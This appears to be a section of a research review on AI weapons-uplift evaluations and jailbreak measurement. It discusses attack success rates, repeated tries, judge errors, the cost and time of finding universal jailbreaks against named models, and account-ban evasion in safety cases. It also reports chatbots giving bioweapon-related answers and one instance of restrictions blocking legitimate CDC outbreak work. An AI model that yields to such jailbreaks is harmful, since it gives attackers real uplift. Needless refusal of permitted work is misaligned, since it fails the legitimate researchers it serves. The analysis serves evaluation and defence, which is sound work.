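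The definition of CB-2 had changed since the spring. The earlier version covered a model that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted at the time that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, and said it would probably revise the wording. The earlier wording would have made it considerably harder to say in June that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold.

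That doesn't show that Anthropic moved the threshold to suit the result. Before it published the Mythos 5 findings, it had announced that it intended to change the threshold, and it restricted the model anyway. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has filters that send advanced biology questions to a less capable model, and only vetted users can get Mythos 5 without them. Still, the evidence is less reassuring than the phrase "threshold not crossed" suggests.

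The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from an exercise with a beneficial aim, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists each worked with Mythos 5 and an expert in using AI models. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work, which the teams did in 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic took the results to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

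Six teams are too few to establish that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, two generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five, and the same result could easily occur if specialists still had a small advantage. Every team used the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Graders estimated the time saved rather than measuring it. A companion trial on new chemical agents had a comparison group, but only seven chemists used the model and three used the internet. It found moderate uplift, but the model made errors in arithmetic and chemical notation that users had to catch themselves.

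### Whether novices or experts matter more

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with degrees in the relevant science. They argue that experts can already plan such attacks, so including them would inflate the measured effect of the model. This is mistaken, because a comparison group of equally trained people without the model would account for what the experts already knew. Their better argument is that most company policies focus on people who would become dangerous only with a model's help. That is a reason to test novices for those policies, but it doesn't show that novices are the larger danger.

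A hypothetical ten-step attack illustrates the source of the disagreement. In this example, a model raises a novice's chance of succeeding at each step from 30% to 50%, and a trained person's from 80% to 90%.

| | Whole attack without the model | Whole attack with the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.0006% | 0.1% | 165 times |
| Trained person | 11% | 35% | 3 times |

The model raises novices' success rate by a far larger ratio, but it adds only about one success per 1,000 attempts by novices, compared with 24 per 100 attempts by trained people. Novices would have to make about 250 times as many attempts to add as much danger. Nobody knows how many people in each group would try, though many more people lack advanced biological training than have it. The argument for worrying about novices therefore depends on how many would try, and it becomes stronger as models bring each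 of them closer to finishing.

Some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that its models help trained people more. In chemical tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model contributed more when the user had more expertise. Specialists testing Mythos Preview could consistently build largely feasible scenarios, while biologists without a weapons background could not.

That contrast is less worrying than it sounds, because Anthropic assumes such specialists could find a credible route without AI. The typical specialist said Mythos Preview saved meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields, and none gave it the highest rating. Saving time for someone who could already succeed adds to the danger only if time was an obstacle, for example because a longer project is more likely to be discovered.

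Several of the specialists independently observed that the model helped users most with subjects they knew little about. This makes the distinction between novices and experts less clear, because a catastrophic attack draws on several fields, and someone with a doctorate in one is close to a beginner in the others. Such a person has laboratory skill but also gaps in knowledge that a model might fill. One specialist cautioned that people may think a model is most helpful outside their own field because they can't see its mistakes there.

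For the models tested so far, people with substantial training probably matter more for catastrophic risk than beginners do. Beginners mostly fail at lab work with or without a model, and the most destructive possibilities involve new agents, which beginners cannot develop. The evidence about trained people is much thinner. It comes mainly from groups of about a dozen or fewer, tested by a company on its own models, and none of these 2026 trials went beyond written work.

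Which safeguards matter also depends on who the attacker is. A filter on a public chatbot can stop a beginner or a lone scientist. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. The company did not believe any state was making this a priority.

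## Jailbreak success rates and the usefulness of the answers

Researchers usually use an attack success rate to measure how easily attackers can get around filters. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) observed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that papers introducing a new jailbreak often claim a rate near 100%. The rate depends on which requests the testers used, how many tries they allowed and what they counted as success, so a high one doesn't prove that safeguards are worthless. Even when the rate is accurate, the answers may be wrong or useless.

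### How a rate is built

Testers apply a jailbreak to a list of requests that a model ought to refuse and collect one or more answers to each. They score the answers with a judge, which is usually a simple word search or another AI model. Many studies then report the success rate as the share of requests with at least one successful answer, which can be far higher than the share of attempts that worked.

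If each try independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At 1% per try, that chance over 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

So the same weakness in the same model can produce a rate of 1% or 98%.

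Readers can't reliably convert between the success rate per try and the share of requests a model answers at least once over many tries, because the average rate per try doesn't show how the successes are spread across requests. Suppose two models each answer 1% of all tries on a list of 100 requests. The first has a 1% chance of answering any request on each try, so after 100 tries per request it has answered about 63 of them at least once. The second always answers one request and never answers the other 99, so its share of requests answered stays at 1% however many tries testers make.

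### Comparisons that don't hold up

Two success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons often fail to meet one or both conditions.

The main example Chouldechova and colleagues give is a 2023 paper by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, which reported that a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established rival. The new method generated 392 answers to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the rival generated only one. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would be enough for a 98% success rate, so the comparison can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival on a new drug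 with three-year survival on an old one.

Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of a large study by Chu and colleagues, in which 17 jailbreaks got about 50 tries per request but the unaltered requests used as a baseline got only one. When they gave the unaltered requests 50 tries too, 83% succeeded on a small Llama 2 model. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent power may have come from repeated tries.

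A success rate can also mislead because of the requests tested. Some of the 160 "harmful" requests in Chu and colleagues' study were questions about things like how subscriptions on adult websites work. The study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Answering such questions doesn't make a model dangerous, and a success rate that includes them isn't evidence about whether jailbroken models would help with weapons.

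Repeated tries are still a legitimate test. Someone planning mass murder is unlikely to give up after one refusal, so a single-try rate understates what a patient attacker can get, but a 392-try rate overstates it if the developer would have banned the account after ten. The right number of tries is the number a real attacker could make, which depends on monitoring and account rules that these experiments leave out. Chouldechova and colleagues also accept that red-teaming can be valuable without measuring a success rate, since one harmful answer proves that a weakness exists.

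### How much depends on the judge

The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models with 50 requests, and scored the results with three judges. The first was a word search that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was an AI model that rated how specific and convincing an answer was. The table gives the average success rate over the three models.

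| | Word search | Trained classifier | AI model rating usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Method B | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Method C | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| All eight methods | 68% | 20% | 27% |

Method A ranked first under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the final answers it got from one model and found that 31 of the 50 only restated the request. The word search counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

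The table doesn't establish that the third judge is right and the others overestimate, because Nguyen and colleagues had no human ratings to check the judges against, and the classifier was stricter than the third judge on methods B and C. But a word search can't tell whether an answer is useful, so a headline rate based on one deserves very little weight.

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still distort a comparison between them if it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers to half of the requests, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. For the second, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured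 rate is 46%.

Judging errors add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100, and a single flagged answer in 100 tries counts as a successful jailbreak, the measured success rate would be 63% even for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

That problem affects the most worrying result from Nguyen and colleagues. They put each of their 50 requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times, without any jailbreak. In the main experiment, which gave the model one try at each unaltered request, no judge recorded a success. Over 100 tries, the word search counted at least one success for all 50 requests, and the judge that rated usefulness did so for 25. A 0.7% chance of success per try would be enough to produce the 25. They take this as a sign that safety training may make harmful answers rare without removing them. However, some of the answers were incoherent or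 off the subject, so the true number may be lower. The model also dates from 2023.

Better judges are possible. In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their scoring lacked criteria specific to each request. Supplying such criteria reduced the variance between judges by at least 76%. But judges that agree could all be making the same mistake. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found large differences in accuracy, even among six that ran on the same AI model. The judges that did best broke the question into parts, such as whether the model refused and how specific its answer was.

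### Empty jailbreaks

The judge that rated usefulness used the scoring rules from StrongREJECT, a test that Souly and colleagues built in 2024. They had tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4. The published example seemed to show the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full answers were mostly vague or incoherent and would not have helped anyone build a bomb. They used the term "empty jailbreaks" for cases like this, in which the model complies but its answer is of little use.

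StrongREJECT scores a refusal as zero. Any other answer gets the average of two ratings, each from 0 to 1, for how specific and how convincing it is. To check the scores, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers. A word search overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT score was off by 0.01.

They then tested 37 jailbreaks with 313 requests on three models. Only two scored above 0.5 on GPT-4o, the strongest of the three. These scores are far below the near-perfect success rates reported in the literature. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works, and one who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would average between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model.

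The judge chose the best answer after seeing all of them. That choice would be difficult for a real attacker, who would have up to 37 answers of very different quality and would need to know which to believe.

Souly and colleagues chose questions about subjects such as fraud, hate speech and illegal goods that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, partly so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A jailbreak that gets full marks on these questions has defeated the safeguards, but it is not evidence of uplift, because the user could have found the same information with a search engine.

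### Whether harmful-sounding answers contain real knowledge

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that models had hallucinated the content of many apparent jailbreaks. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is relevant, factually correct, complete enough to use and, if it describes a procedure, in the right order. This standard is much closer to what matters for a catastrophe, but it would miss cases where a model should have refused and gave a bad answer.

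In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) set jailbreaks aside and tested whether models had any knowledge worth extracting. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on questions drawn from underground manuals and forums. The questions covered drugs, explosives and firearms, and financial fraud.

- On open questions, the models produced 17% to 28% of the expected keywords.
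- On multiple-choice questions with four options, they scored 41% to 62%. A model had to choose correctly three times, with the options in a different order each time.
- On true-or-false questions, they scored 62% to 67%.

Yan and colleagues conclude that jailbreak success rates don't match models' real knowledge. They suggest that many jailbreaks succeed because one model produces a made-up answer that sounds criminal and another, acting as judge, accepts it as real. To test the judges, they replaced the facts in harmful answers with falsehoods but kept the malicious tone, and found that the judges tended to rate the answers by tone.

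The finding about judges is a serious problem for any success rate scored by an AI model. The finding about knowledge is weaker than it looks. Random guessing would pass the multiple-choice questions only 1.6% of the time (0.25³), so scores of 41% to 62% show considerable knowledge. The true-or-false scores are less impressive, since guessing would give 50%. A low keyword score may reflect a lack of knowledge or a correct answer in different words. The answer key is also doubtful. Yan and colleagues describe much of the available information on harmful activities as fragmentary, outdated or contaminated with misinformation. A model whose answer contradicted a bad manual would have lost marks.

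That result can't be extended to biology either. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 outscored most specialists on questions in their own fields, so a lack of book knowledge isn't what would limit a jailbroken model's usefulness there.

### How much accuracy a jailbreak costs

If a model does have the knowledge, a jailbreak may still spoil it on the way out. Measuring this directly would require experts to grade instructions for weapons. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way round the problem. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school maths problems or multiple-choice questions about biology, and then applied eight jailbreaks to get the answers back. The "tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses, counting only the questions it agrees to answer:

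tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without the jailbreak

The loss of accuracy after a jailbreak ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 normally got 94% of school maths questions right, but only about 8% with the most damaging method, a relative drop of 91%. Other methods preserved nearly all of its ability, so getting past a refusal does not have to make a model much less accurate.

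A method's success rate had no clear link to how much it reduced the model's accuracy, so ranking jailbreaks by success rate can put a less useful one first. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right. One jailbreak gets it to answer 99% of requests but lowers its accuracy from 90% to 9%, so the attacker receives correct answers to about 9% of requests. A second works on only half of the requests but doesn't reduce accuracy, so it gives correct answers to 45%, five times as many as the first. An attacker using the second also knows when the jailbreak has failed, because a refusal is obvious and a wrong answer often isn't.

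The largest losses, however, come from an artificial setting in which the researchers had added the refusals themselves. They also reworded maths problems to mention harmful subjects, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, refused most of them because of its existing safety training. Several jailbreaks got past these refusals, some in over 99% of cases, and the largest loss was 26%. This second test is probably the better guide to commercial models of the time.

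### Whether stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, the largest about 50 times the size of the smallest, and found that jailbreaking reduced performance about as much in the bigger models as in the smallest. If that held generally, defenders could count on jailbreaks to make even very capable models perform worse.

But Anthropic's own researchers have since found that a strong model can keep most of its accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their accuracy on five sets of science questions, including text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. With that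 much reasoning, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

The two studies used different models and mostly different jailbreaks, which may explain why they disagree. Zhu and colleagues found that the weaker Claude models often failed because they couldn't understand the altered request, and a more capable model can overcome that. But a better model may not help if the jailbreak has changed the meaning of the question.

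Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's filters, so the average loss in performance across all of them is also an imperfect guide to what an attacker would face. Among those that often do get past, the loss ranged from under 5% to roughly a third. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%, and making the attack better at evading the filters did not make the answers worse. The study also reports each jailbreak's best result from ten ways of asking the questions, and an attacker without an answer key might not find the best way.

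There are better reasons than these to doubt that jailbroken models keep all their dangerous abilities. The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over the models, it was 12% on a test that is mostly recall and 22% on the test that demands the most reasoning, although five tests are too few to establish a pattern. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task that the model had to carry out by itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. Zhu and colleagues also studied only one company's models and used only harmless questions, so they had to assume that the results carry over to harmful ones.

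Small losses in accuracy can also add up over many steps. If a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets all ten right 35% of the time. A 7.7% loss at each step, which lowers the 90% to about 83%, reduces that to 16%. An expert who can spot and correct the mistakes would lose much less.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on this loss when they argue that a model is safe, unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. That is the right default for the strongest models, since a developer that assumed a one-third loss from Haiku 4.5's result would have badly underestimated what an attacker could get from Opus 4.6. Older studies of jailbreaks that produced useless answers are still a good reason to distrust a headline success rate, but they are poor evidence that a newer model's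 answers would be useless.

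## Attempts to break the safeguards of deployed models

If a jailbroken model keeps most of its accuracy, as Anthropic's strongest models did, the risk of catastrophe depends largely on whether finding a working jailbreak takes more effort than an attacker would be willing to make. Expert testers have found a jailbreak for nearly every commercial model they have seriously attacked. Finding one has taken anywhere from ten minutes to more than seven hours, and one group's estimates of the cost range from $58 to more than $14,000. Both people who say safeguards always fail and those who say they are improving can therefore cite good evidence.

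### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that works with the leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of its tests. The Institute's experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. They found one for every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

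The Institute compared how long it took an expert to break the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the later one, an expert had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

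The fortyfold increase comes from only two systems, and it compares using an existing jailbreak on the earlier system with inventing a new one on the later system. If the person who spends seven hours inventing a jailbreak posts it online, later attackers need only minutes until the developer fixes the weakness. How long they need therefore depends on how quickly the developer reacts.

Progress was also uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have had even less success protecting models that people can download and modify.

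More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them. If so, jailbreaks have become harder because a few companies chose to work on safeguards, and they could become easier again if those companies changed their priorities.

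The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable but said "huge strides" were being made. Constantin's (2026) news story, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, put the vulnerability in its headline. The two descriptions are compatible, but they give readers very different impressions of the danger.

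### Why the effort is more informative than the break

Few specialists expected any model to resist jailbreaking indefinitely. After the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the news site Axios suggested that one way to get them lifted was to make sure the company's models couldn't be jailbroken. Axios added that perfect resistance "may be impossible", in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

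An expected result changes an estimate very little. Suppose an observer thinks a model's safeguards are equally likely to be strong enough to make most amateurs give up or too weak to do so. Suppose also that experts would eventually break 98% of strong safeguards and all weak ones. When the observer learns that experts have broken this model's, the chance that the safeguards are strong falls from 50% to 49.5%.

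How long experts take to break safeguards is much more informative than whether they succeed. If 60% of strong safeguards but only 5% of weak ones take experts more than seven hours to break, a break that takes that long raises the chance that the safeguards are strong from 50% to 92%. If 2% of strong safeguards and 50% of weak ones take ten minutes or less, a break that fast lowers the chance from 50% to 4%. These percentages are invented, but time is more informative than success whenever a break is nearly certain and the time varies.

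By the same logic, a failure to break a model would be real news, provided that the testers tried hard enough.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reported such failures for two models. The group built a toolkit that automatically combined known kinds of attack, then ran it against four leading models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The group counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

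The counts in the table come from the group's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For each model, the toolkit assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and experts guided the construction of another 500.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
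| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference. About 2% of the random attacks on Gemini worked, compared with 46% of the expert-guided ones. The dollar figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, so a skilled person could probably break the two weaker models for less.

The $14,200 figure is a lower limit that depends on how long FAR.AI searched. If one random attack in 333 worked on Fable 5, all 1,000 attempts would still have a 5% chance of failing. If the attacks were roughly independent, the random search is therefore good evidence that such attacks work at least 20 times less often on Fable 5 than on Grok, and at least six times less often than on Gemini. This supports the ranking, but these differences are smaller than the "more than a hundredfold" difference in cost that FAR.AI emphasised.

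The two strongest models in the test may still be breakable. FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back, and its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that a model can meet the group's minimum standard without being secure. *Adam Gleave*, AI Frontiers' profile of the group's chief executive, reports that FAR.AI has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer. It also mentions that FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI before release, which is relevant when an OpenAI model does well in the group's tests.

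FAR.AI's result is consistent with the UK Institute's record of breaking every system it tested. The Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, and the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks are newer. The Institute's experts also develop attacks for the particular system they are testing, while FAR.AI mostly recombined familiar ones. A model that resists all the familiar attacks can still fail against one a specialist designs for it.

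Gleave argued that the results show companies need rules imposed from outside, because voluntary commitments have left some of them far behind. He also saw reason for optimism because two companies had shown that much better protection is possible. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a defence that other developers already use.

An attacker refused by one model can try another, so the least-protected model may matter more than the best-protected one. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects that if a major misuse incident happens in the next few years, it will almost certainly involve a system without the best available safeguards. A poorly protected model matters only if it is capable enough to help, since jailbreaking one that knows little about weapons would not be worth $58 to an attacker.

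### The dispute over severity

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that FAR.AI's results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. His criticism of the method is fair, because FAR.AI's definition depends on how many requests an attack gets answered, not on how much the answers would help someone who already has a search engine. Two hundred jailbreaks that produce textbook facts would be less dangerous than one that produces expert guidance on a difficult step.

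But that is a reason to grade the severity of the 249 Gemini jailbreaks, not to assume they were mild. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers assess the severity of reported jailbreaks privately and have an incentive to play it down. They add that confidentiality agreements can stop researchers from publishing their findings. Gleave also has an interest, since his organisation does this kind of testing, but outsiders can't check a severity rating that a company keeps to itself.

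The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund Active Site's trial, has proposed a common scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft from late 2026 that covers only cyberattacks. It gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on four questions:

- how much ability it adds beyond existing tools and models
- how many kinds of task it works for
- how easy it is to use
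- how easy it is to discover

The score for added ability counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the final rating. A jailbreak that gives an attacker only what is available elsewhere scores zero on this measure, however easy it is to use. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

A scale like this would answer Shah's objection, and it comes much closer to measuring uplift than an attack success rate does. Its weakness is that the comparison includes other AI models. If one company protects its model poorly, a jailbreak of a similar model at another company adds less and so scores lower. Ratings could fall from year to year while the total help available to attackers increased.

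### The experts' transcripts and Cisco's tests

In April 2026 the New York Times described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts had shared with it. According to *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, La Nación's Spanish translation of the article, the chatbots explained how to obtain genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it in public places.

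David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested a model for a company before its release. He said it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", and he was so shaken that he went for a walk. The company then added safeguards, but he considered them insufficient. Because the model was unreleased, his account is better evidence of what information models can provide than of how well the products people use are protected. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the newspaper reported that even publicly available models had given detailed answers.

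SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. That the information is public is weak reassurance, because a model can help people by finding, selecting and combining it. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of people succeeded with only the internet, that ratio would mean about 34% succeeded with a model.

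The claim about real-world harm has more support, but that support comes from evidence about the later steps of an attack. Active Site's volunteers had models without safety filters and still mostly failed at the laboratory work. Most experts who spoke to the New York Times thought a major biological catastrophe remained unlikely, although dozens of them said AI was one of several technologies that had significantly increased the risk. In September Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that chatbots' net effect on present biosecurity risk was fairly limited, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr. He was more concerned about future models designed for biological research.

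The transcripts show that the safeguards had gaps, which specialists already knew, but they don't show how often chatbots give such answers. Experts chose them from an unknown number of conversations and had little reason to send a newspaper the refusals. A dozen alarming answers could have come from 20 attempts or from 2,000.

In July the Wall Street Journal reported on tests by Cisco, which sells AI security products. Cisco's researchers got potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the newspaper that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough.

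The seven-hour and five-turn figures measure different things. Seven hours is how long the UK Institute's search for a universal jailbreak took, while five turns is the length of a conversation that ended in a dangerous answer. Anthropic's filters deliberately cover only a narrow range of material, so a tester could get an alarming answer from outside that range without breaking the filters.

A test's format can also change the result greatly. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared attack success rates for single messages and for longer conversations. The two rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. Ranking models on only one format could therefore put them in the wrong order.

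Tighter filters would make models less useful for legitimate work. Digital Trends also reported that Claude's restrictions had interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make models refuse large numbers of biology questions because drug developers and public health workers rely on the answers.

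### How red-team effort becomes a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues judge whether a given amount of effort is enough by adding red-teamers' hours to the time an attack would take. The calculation is part of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some limit. Their safety case is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause mass harm if it had no safeguards.

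Specialists first write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Paid red-teamers then try to get answers, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). In the main test, red-teamers whose accounts the developer would have banned can continue, but time is added to their totals. A different team tries to open new accounts despite the identity checks, and the time this takes determines how much is added.

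The result is a curve showing the total time needed to get any number of requests past the safeguards. The developer uses it to shift a second curve, which gives an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of work with an unrestricted model. If an attacker needs answers to r requests and makes Q requests a week, the shift is:

chance of success with safeguards after (r ÷ Q + evasion time for r requests) = chance of success without safeguards after (r ÷ Q)

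In other words, the attacker gets equally far but takes longer, and some attackers give up before they get there. The risk the model adds is then:

added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance of success with the safeguarded model − average chance without any model)

The averages account for how long different people would persist. In a simplified example, preparing an attack takes 1,000 hours without a model and 480 hours with an unrestricted one. Anyone who finishes the preparation has a 2% chance of success. The table covers 1,000 people who start preparing.

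| Situation | Hours needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Model without safeguards | 480 | 200 | 4.0 |
| One seven-hour jailbreak that keeps working | 487 | 198 | 4.0 |
| A new seven-hour jailbreak for every eight hours of use | 900 | 50 | 1.0 |

Taking seven hours to find a single jailbreak barely slows an attacker whose project takes months. In this example, a one-off search would have to take 520 hours to cancel out the model's help. But if the developer detects each jailbreak and fixes it after eight hours of use, the attacker needs 60 jailbreaks, and most of the risk added by the model disappears.

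This seriously weakens the hopeful reading of the UK Institute's result. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours shows that safeguards have improved, but it would hardly slow a determined expert unless the developer also closed jailbreaks quickly or banned the people who used them. It could stop a novice, who might search for weeks without success. FAR.AI's dollar figures also need careful interpretation. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, and many such people could afford a $14,200 search. FAR.AI says its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with its toolkit, not what one would sell for.

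A hypothetical developer keeps testing its model after release. It pays a bounty to people who report jailbreaks, and these bounty hunters can act as a permanent red team. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay, and updates its filters every 24 hours. An unclaimed bounty is reassuring only if capable people spent a lot of time trying to win it, so a developer should publish how many people took part and how many hours they spent, along with the result.

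#### The assumptions that matter most

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose each one so that it overstates the risk. They call the calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Four assumptions have a particularly large effect on the result.

The estimate is based on a fixed number of attempts. But if technical difficulty keeps most people from trying, a widely shared jailbreak could lead more of them to start, and the estimate would be too low.

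Judging safeguards only by the time an attacker loses makes them look less useful than they are. A person planning mass murder may care more about being reported to the police than about losing a week.

A red team of skilled, well-paid people is plausibly better at finding jailbreaks than any single novice attacker. After release, however, a much larger group starts looking, including hobbyists who mean no harm but publish what they find. An attacker can then use the work of the best person in that group.

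The developer can react before much harm is done. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. The three-month delay depends on the example's inputs, which assume that attackers need long periods of help. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to justify if an attacker could do great harm with a few requests, and they leave threats that develop within days as an open problem.

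The calculation also depends on its baseline, a world without the developer's model, where an attacker may still have access to a rival's. If the rival's model is equally capable and costs $58 to break, the developer can truthfully report that its own model adds little risk, even if its safeguards are poor. Every company could make the same argument by pointing to the others' models, while the total risk stayed high.

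The UK AI Security Institute makes a more limited case for safeguards that skilled attackers can eventually beat. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so many other models, some with no safeguards, will later be able to do what only the leading models can do now. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available. The Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies could use that time to strengthen other defences, such as the screening of DNA orders, so that an attacker who later gets the help still can't obtain the materials.

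## Open-weight models and the argument from marginal risk

A company that hosts its own model can ban accounts, fix jailbreaks and watch for misuse. It loses these controls when it publishes the model's parameters, because people can then run and alter their own copies, which nobody can recall. The main argument for publishing anyway is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools and models make possible. If an attacker can already download something just as useful, another open-weight model gives them nothing new.

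That argument corrects a real error in some early studies. Its weakness is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

### The 2023 dispute over a missing comparison

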